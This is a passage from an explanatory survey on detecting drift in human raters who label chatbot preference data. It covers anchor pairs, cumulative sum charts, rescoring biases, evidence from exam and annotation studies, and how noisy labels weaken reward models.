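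Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "cheap signals". Their example is reviewers who rank work by its authors' institutions. They cite a 2016 paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, subtitled "Peer-prediction makes things worse". Rewriting all responses to the same length would remove one such signal, but raters would no longer be judging what the chatbot wrote.

Honest raters with minority tastes can lose money under the bonus–penalty rule. Suppose 20% of raters rank responses in exactly the opposite order from the other 80%, and nobody makes errors. An honest member of the minority loses 0.40 per comparison on average and would earn 0.40 by reporting the opposite of her view. Chen, Feng and Yu recognise that polarised preferences break their assumptions, and suggest that the rule suits questions with widely shared standards, such as the quality of a chatbot's answers.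 If the minority learned to imitate the majority on matters of taste, the agreement rate would rise and the labels would look better. But the developer would lose the evidence that tastes differed.

High payments are not evidence of stable judgement either. Both rules score a rater against her peers, so if all the raters came to dislike long answers over the same few months, their payments could stay the same. If one rater's payments fell, she or her peers may have changed, or the newer pairs may be closer in quality. The rules also reward a rater for honestly reporting what she thinks today, even if she thought the opposite last month.

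## How to detect drift

Drift is a lasting change in how a rater, or a group of raters, judges the same material. If a rater drifts between January and June, their choice probabilities on a fixed set of pairs change and stay changed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a similar definition for experts who take over hard cases from a computer, in which the expert's answers to a given case change over time while the correct answers stay the same.

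A radiologist might tire during the morning and recover after lunch. Similar tiredness in preference raters is temporary, but it can look like drift if a project checks them in the morning in January and in the afternoon in June. Scheduling the checks at random times during the working day prevents this.

### Three forms of drift

Suppose that in January Mara's log-odds of choosing response A over response B are

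2 × (A's lead in accuracy) + 0.5 × (A's lead in length)

with each lead measured in some standard unit. By June her choices could have become noisier, which halves both weights. She could have started to care more about length, which raises the second weight to 2. Or she could have acquired a position bias, which adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response is on the left. The table gives her chance of picking A when A is on the left and each lead is one unit.

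| | A more accurate, same length | A more accurate but shorter | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 88% | 82% | 50% |
| Noisier choices | 73% | 68% | 50% |
| More weight on length | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Bonus for the left side | 95% | 92% | 73% |

Checking Mara only on pairs of equal length would not reveal her new preference for long answers. The project needs some pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter. The position bias lowers the three figures to 73%, 62% and 27% when A is on the right, but averaged over both sides they are 84%, 77% and 50%, which could be mistaken for a slight increase in noise. The share of left-hand choices shows the bias directly.

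Comparisons cannot detect a rater who becomes harsher on every response, because severity cancels.

### Other changes that look like drift

A project's agreement and retest rates can change even if no rater does. Suppose the chatbots being compared become more alike, so the typical gap in quality between two responses falls from 1.5 to 1. Two raters who both follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will then agree on 61% of pairs instead of 70%, and their retest rates will fall by the same amount. Harder prompts can have a similar effect.

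Hiring can also shift the pooled labels, even if each rater judges the same way throughout. If 30% of the January raters preferred long answers and 50% of the June raters do, the labels shift towards longer answers. This shift needs a different remedy from drift in individual raters, since retraining won't help raters who have always held the same view.

New guidelines are supposed to change the labels. If a project tells its raters in March to penalise padding, a rater who follows this instruction will contradict her January choices, and a check against those choices will count her changed labels as errors. The project therefore needs to record the date of every change to the instructions and collect new reference labels for the affected pairs.

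### When everyone drifts together

Suppose a team compares pairs of responses, and the more accurate response is also the longer one in half of the pairs. In January each rater picks the more accurate response 85% of the time, but by June each picks the longer one 85% of the time. Two raters agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²) in both months, so the agreement rate does not reveal the drift.

Comparing choices across time reveals the drift. June choices match January choices 74.5% of the time on pairs where the accurate response is also the longer one, but only 25.5% on the rest, for an overall match rate of 50%.

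Experts who set the reference labels can drift in the same way. If experts and raters read the same chatbot answers every day, both groups may come to expect long answers, and the raters' accuracy against new expert labels will stay level despite the drift. A project can test for this by keeping the original reference labels and asking the experts to judge some of those pairs again without seeing their earlier labels. A difference between the two sets of labels doesn't show which standard was better, because the experts may have learned something in the meantime.

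### Anchors, re-judging and overlapping cohorts

The most direct way to detect drift is to mix fixed pairs, called anchor pairs, into the daily work and repeat them over the months. School testing uses a similar method. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programmes add responses that experts have already scored to the live pool. Supervisors then use a rater's agreement with the experts to decide whether to retrain or dismiss the rater, or rescore their work.

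An anchor doesn't need a correct answer. For questions of taste, a project can count a match whenever a rater repeats her own January choice or picks what most January raters picked. The baseline match rate will be well below 100%, but only a change from it matters for detecting drift.

Anchors have to be chosen at the start of a project. A project without them can have its current raters judge old pairs from its archive. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, describe the same step for exams that reuse a question, where the new raters score papers from the earlier sitting. The raters should not see the earlier labels or know which pairs are old, so the old pairs should be mixed in with new ones and have the same format. Because different people may have supplied the two sets of labels, this design measures change in the whole pool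 and cannot by itself separate drift in individual raters from the effect of hiring new ones.

Overlapping cohorts can show whether new raters judge differently from the ones they replace. Before a group of raters leaves, it spends a few weeks judging the same pairs as its replacements. If the old raters pick the more accurate response in 80% of these pairs and the new ones in 65%, the labels will shift when the old group leaves. But the overlap compares the groups only during those weeks. The old raters may have drifted earlier and passed their new habits on while training the newcomers, in which case the two groups will agree. Having the old raters judge the same anchor pairs early on and again during the overlap would reveal this.

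### How the choice of old items can create false drift

Re-judging old material can make unchanged raters look as though they have drifted if the material is selected by its first score. Testing programmes usually select papers for rescoring this way, for instance by taking equal numbers from each score so that rare scores are well represented. Researchers at ETS, the American testing organisation, have studied this statistical problem in detail.

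Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) give a deliberately extreme example in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Raters score responses 1 or 2, and the second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2 regardless of the first. The rows below differ only in which 100 responses were selected.

| Responses first scored 1 | Responses first scored 2 | Average first score | Average second score | Paired t |
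|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.83 |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −4.66 |

A t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction normally counts as significant. The ordinary test would therefore show no change in the first row, much harsher raters in the second and more lenient ones in the third, although the raters behave identically in all three. The cause is regression to the mean. A noisy first score of 2 is partly luck, so a batch full of 2s will tend to score lower the second time. The t-test assumes the first scores arose by chance, but the selection fixed them.

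Kappa also depends on the mix of scores in the rescored sample, even when the scoring itself doesn't change. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example in which 80% of responses get a 1 and the rest get a 0. A second rater confirms 90% of the 1s and 60% of the 0s. If the rescored sample has the same 80/20 split, kappa is 0.50. It falls to 0.41 if 90% of the sample are 1s and rises to 0.525 if 70% are. The paper adds that an unlucky selection of responses to rescore can leave almost no chance of detecting real drift.

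The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a second 1 after a first 1 with the odds after a first 0, is 13.5 in all three cases. McClellan and colleagues show that the selection never affects it, which makes it attractive for choices between two responses. They are unsure how to apply it to longer scales. The odds ratio also misses drift that changes both odds by the same factor. For example, if raters begin to favour the left side and the odds of a left-hand choice double whatever the first choice was, the odds ratio stays the same.

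Preference projects can mistake a selection effect for drift when they choose anchors on which raters agreed. Suppose every pair has a favourite that raters pick 80% of the time, and a project keeps as anchors only the pairs on which two January raters agreed. A third rater will match them on about 76% of these pairs, whether in January or June. If the project uses the original 100% agreement as its baseline, it will record a drop of about 24 points even though the raters haven't changed. The baseline must come from fresh judgements made in the first period, after the anchors were chosen.

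Donoghue and Sgammato's tests for drift use a second score that other raters gave to a sample of responses on the first occasion. The analyst groups the responses by first score, compares the second scores in each group with the ones today's raters give, and combines the differences into a single test. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 responses, the usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each score, and worked well only when the sample kept the original proportions. The new tests gave false alarms about 2% of the time, however the sample was chosen. The version that adds up the differences, weighted by how common each first score was, detected real changes slightly more often than the others.

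For preference labels, it may be better to square the differences before adding them. Suppose two raters made the same choice on 75% of double-judged pairs in January, and today's raters match the first January choice on 65%. Each period has 200 pairs with a first choice of "left" and 200 with "right". The share of second "left" choices falls from 75% to 65% after a first "left" and rises from 25% to 35% after a first "right". Each difference is about 2.2 standard errors, but they have opposite signs, so they add up to zero. Squaring them first gives a total of 9.6, well above the 5% threshold of 6.0. The weighted sum suits the one-directional shifts that dominate exam scoring and would also detect a new position bias, but the sum of squares is better for detecting noisier choices.

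Both versions need a baseline of pairs that two people judged in the first period. If the project collected only one label per pair, later analysis can't recover that baseline.

### A running chart of anchor results

Anchor results arrive a few at a time, and project staff will want to catch problems before the quarter ends. Factories use control charts to catch problems early, and Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018), in *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses*, applied one of the oldest kinds, the Shewhart chart, to language tests. A Shewhart chart tests each batch of results separately. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, accumulates evidence across results, so it can detect a moderate change that no single batch would show.

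Suppose a rater normally matches 85% of the anchors, and the project wants to know if this falls to 75%. Each result moves the chart by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 75% than at 85%:

- match: ln(0.75/0.85) = −0.125
- miss: ln(0.25/0.15) = +0.511

The chart starts at zero and never goes below it, because otherwise a long run of matches would push it far below zero and hide a later decline. It raises an alarm at 3. One miss raises it to 0.511, and four matches then bring it almost back to zero. Six misses in a row set off the alarm, as do 10 misses among 26 anchors if the chart doesn't fall back to zero along the way. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, explain that for a given rate of false alarms, no other chart detects the targeted drop faster on average if the drop is present from the start.

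After a drop to 75%, this chart takes about 67 anchors on average to reach 3, or roughly seven working days at 10 anchors a day. If the rater hasn't changed, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 700 anchors, or 70 working days.

The alternative is a fixed before-and-after test. It needs about 250 anchors in each period, or 25 days before the change and 25 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level.

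Comparing seven days with 25 overstates the chart's advantage, because over 250 anchors the chart has roughly a 30% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for the test. Raising the alarm level to 5 makes the comparison fairer. False alarms then come about once in 6,000 anchors, a 4% chance over 250, and the average delay grows to about 125 anchors. The chart is still twice as fast, and it doesn't require anyone to guess when the change happened, whereas the test loses power if half of its second period falls before the drop.

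Part of the chart's remaining advantage over a fixed test comes from treating the 85% baseline as exact. A fixed test that did the same would need only about 115 new anchors. But a baseline estimated from 250 anchors has a margin of error of more than 4 points. If the rater's true baseline is 82%, the chart with an alarm level of 3 will raise a false alarm about every 250 anchors instead of every 700.

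The chart also reacts slowly to changes smaller than the one it was built for. After a fall to 80%, the upward and downward steps nearly balance, so an alarm takes about 150 anchors. The chart doesn't detect improvements. A second chart with its steps set for a rise, say from 85% to 92%, would be worth running, since a sudden improvement may mean that the answers have leaked.

Anchors differ in difficulty, so a run of close pairs could set off the alarm even if the rater hasn't drifted. High-risk patients cause the same problem when monitoring surgeons, so Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adjusted the chart for each patient's risk. For raters, each anchor would have its own baseline. The fall from 85% to 75% multiplies the odds of a miss by 1.9, and applying that factor to each anchor's odds gives the amount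 the chart moves after a match or a miss. A miss then adds 0.62 on an easy anchor that raters normally match 98% of the time, and 0.37 on a close one that they normally match 65% of the time.

The calculations so far assume that one result doesn't influence the next. Mousavi and Reynolds tested a chart for a defect rate of 1% with and without this assumption. False alarms came about every 29,000 observations when results were independent, every 12,700 when neighbouring results had a correlation of 0.1, and every 7,000 when the correlation was 0.2. A rater's misses may cluster when the rater is tired, so a project should avoid presenting all 10 anchors in one block. Mousavi and Reynolds also developed a chart whose steps depend on the previous result as well as the current one.

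### False alarms across many raters

False alarms add up across a team. If each rater's chart gives one false alarm every 70 working days, 40 raters will produce about three in a five-day week. If real drift is rare, most of the raters the manager calls in will not have drifted. Raising the alarm level to 5 reduces the team's false alarms to about one every 15 working days, but a real drop then takes 12 or 13 days to detect instead of seven. Fixed tests have the same problem, since 40 tests at the 5% level flag two unchanged raters per round on average.

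A low threshold is more practical when the first response to an alarm takes little effort. The project could give the rater 50 extra anchors over the next few days and act only if these also show a decline. It should judge the decline on the extra anchors alone, because the ones that set off the alarm would include any run of bad luck that contributed to it.

Shared drift needs a separate chart that pools results from all raters. Forty raters produce 400 anchor results a day, so a pooled chart would usually detect a fall of 10 points within a day. Detecting a shared fall of 2 points, from 85% to 83%, with a fixed test takes about 5,300 results per period, or 13 days, if the results are independent. A chart for one rater could not detect a change that small in a reasonable time. If many raters set off alarms in the same week, a new instruction or a fault in the anchors is a more likely explanation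 than separate lapses.

### Models with moving parameters

Anchors use up labels that a project could have spent on new pairs. A statistical model can also look for drift in the ordinary labels. The dynamic Bradley–Terry model, which sports statisticians use to follow teams over a season, lets each score take a small random step from one period to the next. To follow raters instead, we can let a rater's discrimination move:

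discrimination this month = discrimination last month + random step

The same rule can apply to the weight on length or the bonus for the left side. The analyst also has to choose or estimate the typical size of a step. Large steps let the estimates follow a sudden change but also noise, while small steps give smooth curves that make a sudden change look gradual.

In *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park developed models of drift in exam scoring. When raters compare responses, the model also has to separate a rater's discrimination from the gap in quality between the responses. If Mara picks the better response less often in June than in January, her discrimination may have fallen, or the newer responses may be closer in quality.

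Detecting drift requires a fixed reference. Anchors provide one, since the text of a response doesn't change and the model can hold its score constant. New pairs that several raters share are a weaker reference, because they show only whether one rater has moved relative to the others. Assuming that the average rater never changes rules out shared drift from the start.

Changes in raters' taste are somewhat easier to track than changes in noise. A computer can count the words in every new response, so a statistical model can estimate each month how much length affects raters' choices. But if a new chatbot's long answers are more accurate than its predecessor's, raters will pick long answers more often even if their standards haven't changed.

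A change-point test looks for a single date on which the rater changed. It fits one agreement rate to the whole record, then fits separate rates before and after each possible date, and picks the date that improves the fit most. For 500 anchor results with 85% agreement in the first half and 75% in the second, splitting the record in the middle raises twice the log-likelihood by 7.9. If the project team had chosen that date in advance, perhaps because the guidelines changed then, an increase above 3.8 would be significant at the 5% level. If the team searched every date except those near the two ends, the threshold would be almost 9, because the best of many splits can improve the fit substantially even when nothing has changed. The same method works with a full Bradley–Terry model instead of an agreement rate, but it then also needs anchors to separate changes in the rater from changes in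 the responses.

Mou and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the shape of drift. They train a neural network to decide whether the computer or the human expert should handle each case, based on the case and whether the expert's latest checked answer was right. Their method consistently beat systems that ignored time in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in those tests were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people. Training also required the correct answer to every case.

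The amount of data limits all these models. Even all 75 labels from the average HelpSteer2 rater give only a rough estimate of discrimination. Dividing them among six months raises the margin of error for each month to about 1.2, when the true value is 1. Such a model can track the average of a large pool of raters, but its estimates for most individual raters would mainly reflect noise.

### How anchors wear out

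Anchors become less useful the more often raters see them. A rater who recognises a pair may repeat the old answer from memory, which hides drift. Suppose Mara's agreement on unfamiliar anchors has fallen from 85% to 75%, but she remembers 40% of the anchors and still answers those as she did in January. Her overall agreement is then 79%. A fixed test needs about 640 anchors per period to detect this six-point drop, compared with 250 for the full ten-point drop.

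A large stock of anchor pairs helps keep raters from recognizing repeats. At 10 anchors a day, a rater sees about 2,500 in a working year, so avoiding any repeats that year takes that many. If pairs can be shown again after 60 working days, 600 are enough. Memorable pairs, such as those with a funny mistake, make poor anchors however large the stock is.

Answers to the anchors can also leak when raters talk to each other or when a supervisor uses an anchor as an example in a training session. The risk grows when pay or continued employment depends on the anchors. Ordinary attention checks can't replace hidden anchors. Mou and colleagues found nine raters who passed such checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 points within one session.

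A project can test for memory and leakage by holding back part of its original stock of anchors. If raters match 90% of the anchors that have been in circulation since January but only 78% of comparable January anchors that nobody has seen before, memory or leakage probably explains the difference, and the 78% is the better measure of current judgement. The project should choose the reserved pairs at random, because leftover pairs may be harder.

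Even an anchor that nobody has seen can go out of date. A response that was correct in January may be wrong by June, for instance if it names the holder of a public office. Chatbots also improve, so old responses look clumsy next to new ones, and raters can then spot the anchors by their style and take more care over them. The anchor pairs may also stop representing the raters' current work, since a rater can still catch the obvious errors of older chatbots after losing the ability to separate two good answers from newer ones.

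Projects have to replace anchors gradually. For a month or so, raters judge both the old and the new anchors, which gives the new ones a baseline while the old ones still show whether the raters have changed. Each replacement adds some error. If each has an independent margin of error of 2 points, four successive replacements have a combined margin of 4, so a project that renews its anchors every quarter could miss a shared drift of 3 points over a year. Keeping a small core of anchors for the whole year, and showing them rarely, allows a direct comparison between the start and end of the year.

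## What has been observed when raters are followed over time

Very few studies of people who choose between chatbot responses have followed them for longer than a few days. Most of the evidence on drift comes from studies of people who sort photographs, label tweets or score exams. Those studies cover periods ranging from a single session to twelve years.

### Within a session

For CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. On average they were right 94.9% of the time. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's first 100 answers with the second 100 and found that accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, or 0.7%.

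If every worker had the average accuracy throughout, chance alone would produce only about one fall of that size. Harder photographs do not explain the falls either, because other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs. But some of the 18 workers were little more accurate than random guessing for most of the session, so they probably never paid attention. Half of the 18 failed the attention checks.

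Mou and colleagues describe three of the 18 in detail. They chose these three because their accuracy changed in distinctive ways, which gave the researchers realistic curves for simulating experts who drift. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% for about 20 photographs and then recovered fully. The third improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. These three are not typical, since more than 99% of the workers had no fall of more than 10 points.

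Longer and more demanding work may produce larger changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They also cite a study that compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the versions senior staff approved. The drafts generally matched the approved versions less closely as the day went on, with a temporary recovery around lunch that was smaller towards the end of the week. The closeness of the match is only a rough guide to accuracy, because senior staff also reword correct reports.

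### From one batch to the next

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students worked through seven batches between mid-March and late May. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth.

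The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

Run length also depends on how common each label is, however. For a careful rater who sees the tweets in random order, the average run is

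1 / (1 − sum of the squared shares of each label)

In the final data, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.56 identical labels. If a later batch were 5% positive, 46% negative and 46% neutral, the average would be 1.74 with no loss of attention. Run lengths would show that students were labelling without paying attention only if the runs were longer than each batch's mix of labels predicts.

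The three students agreed more when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in the same way. But the students may have been sitting together, since they stayed within a minute of one another on 901 tweets. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have discussed the hard cases.

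The average gap between the first and last label on a tweet also grew, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last, as the students' tests and deadlines approached. This makes it hard to separate the effects of fatigue and drift from the effect of working apart. No student labelled the same tweet twice, so the data cannot show whether any one student's judgements changed.

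The study in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) included hidden repeats. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than" from papers on language technology and marked the ones that annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 early sentences appeared again later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 repeated sentences (76%), and the other to 67 (84%).

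The more consistent researcher was nevertheless annoyed more often in the second batch. The table shows the share of sentences from 2026 papers that each person found annoying, including a third set they labelled later.

| | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with 76% repeated | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| Researcher with 84% repeated | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The second researcher's rate rose between the two batches but stayed flat within each. The hidden repeats could not reveal this change, because each repeat seems to have been in the same batch as the original sentence. The difference is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The rise doesn't look like drift, since the rate was back to 5.0% in the later set.

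The first researcher reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, which fits the rise to 17.9%. But the later set contained different sentences, mixed with text written by GPT models, and either change could also have affected the rate. Both raters were authors of the study and expected the 2026 sentences to be more annoying. They did not know which papers the sentences came from, but they labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first. They also judged single sentences, so their results provide little evidence of how stable a choice between two responses would be.

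### Exam raters over days and years

Exam researchers have followed raters for longer, usually to see whether their severity changes. In 2000, Congdon and McQueen reported on 16 raters who scored the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. The severity of 10 raters differed significantly between the first and last days. In 2011, Leckie and Baird found no significant overall drift among raters of a national writing test in England, but the severity of individual raters was unstable.

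These changes can be large compared with the lasting differences between raters. In 2009, Harik and colleagues studied a clinical skills exam for doctors in the United States and tested whether scores could be corrected with earlier estimates of each rater's severity. The corrections became much less useful over months, and in some cases they made the scores worse.

A simple model shows what a harmful correction implies. Suppose that each rater's severity has a stable part and a part that changes independently from one period to the next, and let r be the stable part's share of the variance. Subtracting last period's severity from this period's scores leaves an error with 2(1 − r) times the original variance. The correction therefore helps only if r is above 0.5. If it makes the scores worse, the changing part must be larger than the stable part. (Errors in estimating the old severity count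 as part of the change here, so the raters themselves may have changed less than this suggests.)

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers the longest period, from 2002 to 2014. It used one measure of severity and two of consistency to examine a large group of raters of the writing paper in a national English exam. Individual raters were not stable on these measures, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict how they would score the next year's exam from how they scored the last. Old data also became less useful as the group's membership changed.

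Even so, the effect on exam results can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research on several administrations of a large testing programme. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short answers in English. Essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes shifted students' final scores by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in this result. A small effect is still plausible, because opposite changes partly cancel when a final score combines many items.

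Much of this evidence has little bearing on preference labels, because a change in a rater's severity affects both of the responses being compared and so cancels out. Changes in consistency matter more. A rater who becomes less consistent at scoring essays could well become less consistent at comparing them too, though these exam studies did not test this.

### Repeated choices between two options

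The clearest evidence of drift in pairwise choices comes from the experiments with gambles, where Birnbaum found signs that most students' preferences had shifted gradually. But the students were weighing sums of money and chances of winning, which is very different from comparing two long answers to a question.

Comparative judgement of school essays would be a closer match to preference data, since teachers compare two pieces of writing at a time, but studies that follow the same judges for months are hard to find.

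The longest published retest for chatbot responses seems to be in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which showed raters the same pairs again after three days. The result can't distinguish drift from ordinary noise, which would make raters change as many of their choices after three hours as after three months. Measuring drift would have required repeats at both short and long delays, to see whether raters changed more of their choices as the delay grew.

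### What could explain the changes

Fatigue, learning, new criteria and mood could all change a rater's choices, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | When choices change | How they change |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | During a session, with recovery after a break | More noise |
| Learning | Mostly early on, and the gains last | Less noise, often with faster work |
| New criteria | Gradually or after a particular event, with no recovery after a break | A shift on certain kinds of item, with choices still repeatable |
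| Mood or stress | For as long as the conditions last | A shift in one direction, often in several people at once |

Fatigue best explains the pattern in the radiology reports, because their agreement with the final version recovered around lunch. It could also explain why the worker did well on 120 photographs and then got much worse, although boredom would produce the same pattern. The session ended before anyone could see whether a break would help.

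The Setswana labels are harder to explain. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still high, which suggests they were learning. Agreement fell most sharply only after their speed had levelled off, so hurrying is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in agreement.

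Abdulmumin and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of how the students' disagreements changed. In one part of the paper, confusion between negative and neutral tweets increases in the later batches while some other kinds of confusion remain rare. This would fit a change in how the students interpreted the labels, which should mainly affect particular borderline cases. In another part, that confusion is stable and agreement falls because disagreements increase across all labels, as they should if the students had stopped paying attention.

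In the study of annoying sentences, fatigue doesn't fit the second researcher's results, because the rate didn't rise within either batch. A lasting change of criteria doesn't fit well either, because the rate later fell back. A difference in mood between the days could explain the results, but with so few annoying sentences, chance could explain them equally well.

### The rater-state hypothesis

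Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over ones that soon move on to advice. The stress might come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or from content moderation that the same people do at other times. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same disturbing material might all shift in the same direction, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the change.

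Collecting more labels would not remove such a shift. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing the validating response by δ, the share of all labels that favour that response rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, and a pair that would have split 50 to 50 splits 53 to 47.

Similarity between raters also makes the average less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. These raters' labels are only as informative as those of 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48, independent raters. Nobody has measured these correlations in preference work, and all the numbers here are illustrative.

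The hypothesis predicts that raters will prefer validating responses more strongly the longer they work with distressing content. Testing this requires companies' private records of what each rater saw and chose. The other four predictions concern the finished chatbots. For example, an affected chatbot should be unusually validating when a user describes grief or loneliness, but not when the user asks a factual question. It should also be more willing to offer support when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, where another chatbot might refuse to engage.

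Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test some of these predictions. The audit would give each chatbot 200 prompts, split equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five responses to each prompt. Software would then measure features such as how often a response uses validating phrases and how early it first offers validation.

The planned pilot would apply these measures to three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. It could not show how the state of human raters affects their choices, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for that model's newly generated comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pilot as a test of the measures. They also acknowledge that a chatbot may be warm because its developer designed it that way.

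Nobody has yet shown this effect in real preference raters. Most evidence that data work can harm workers psychologically comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it concerns their wellbeing, not their choices between responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because they could harm participants. Company records could also provide evidence against the hypothesis if raters' choices stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions.

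### Habits that persist

Individual raters also have habits that remain recognisable across many items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who read the same pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"). They also explained their decisions in writing. The four agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.41, and one chose "neutral" more often than the others.

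The researchers trained a classifier to recognise who had written an explanation. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed the part that came from the sentences it discussed. The classifier identified the writer of a single explanation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it used the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. Averaging works because the topics vary between explanations while the writer's habits recur.

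This is evidence that raters are not interchangeable, but only weak evidence against drift. The researchers trained the classifier on 250 sentence pairs and tested it on 250 others, without separating early work from late work. If all four people had changed halfway through, both sets could have included explanations from before and after the change, and the classifier might still have told the four people apart. A better test of stability would train it on each person's earliest explanations and test it on their latest. Even that would mainly test how people explain their decisions, and someone can become stricter about what counts as a contradiction while keeping the same writing style.

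## What inconsistency does to trained models, and how to use the measurements

Random errors in preference labels usually shrink the gap between two responses' scores long before they change which response scores higher. Suppose raters choose response A over B 90% of the time, and 16% of the labels then flip at random. A's share of the labels falls to 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.90, or 77%. A reward model that fits these labels still scores A higher than B, but A's lead, which equals the log-odds of its share, is 1.22 instead of 2.20.

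Strong preferences lose the largest share of their log-odds. At the same flip rate, a 60% preference keeps about two thirds (0.27 of 0.41), but a 99% preference keeps about a third (1.61 of 4.60), and a unanimous preference appears as 84%.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In a separate experiment from the one on choice blindness, Wu randomly swapped labels in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, trained two reward models on them, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested both on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The table shows the arithmetic for a 90% preference alongside the accuracy that the smaller model lost.

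| Labels swapped | A 90% preference appears as | Log-odds | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

The reward margin, the average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one, halved for DeBERTa when Wu swapped 16.3% of the labels and for Gemma at 32.6%. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at such rates, which is fair at 10%. But the model trained on clean labels was only about 17 points better than chance, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of that advantage.

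Accuracy falls slowly partly because the dataset is so large. On close pairs, a label with a flip rate of e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. At 30% that is 16%, so the 160,800 labels are worth about 26,000 clean ones, which is still enough to learn most of the pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes a similar decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary. (An arbitrary choice between two responses is right half the time, so this corresponds to flipping about a quarter of the labels.)

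The Gemma result doesn't quite fit the arithmetic. A flip rate of e shrinks every gap to at most 1 − 2e of its original size, so a model that fitted the choice probabilities exactly would lose at least half its margin at a flip rate of 25%. Gemma's margin must also depend on how the model trains.

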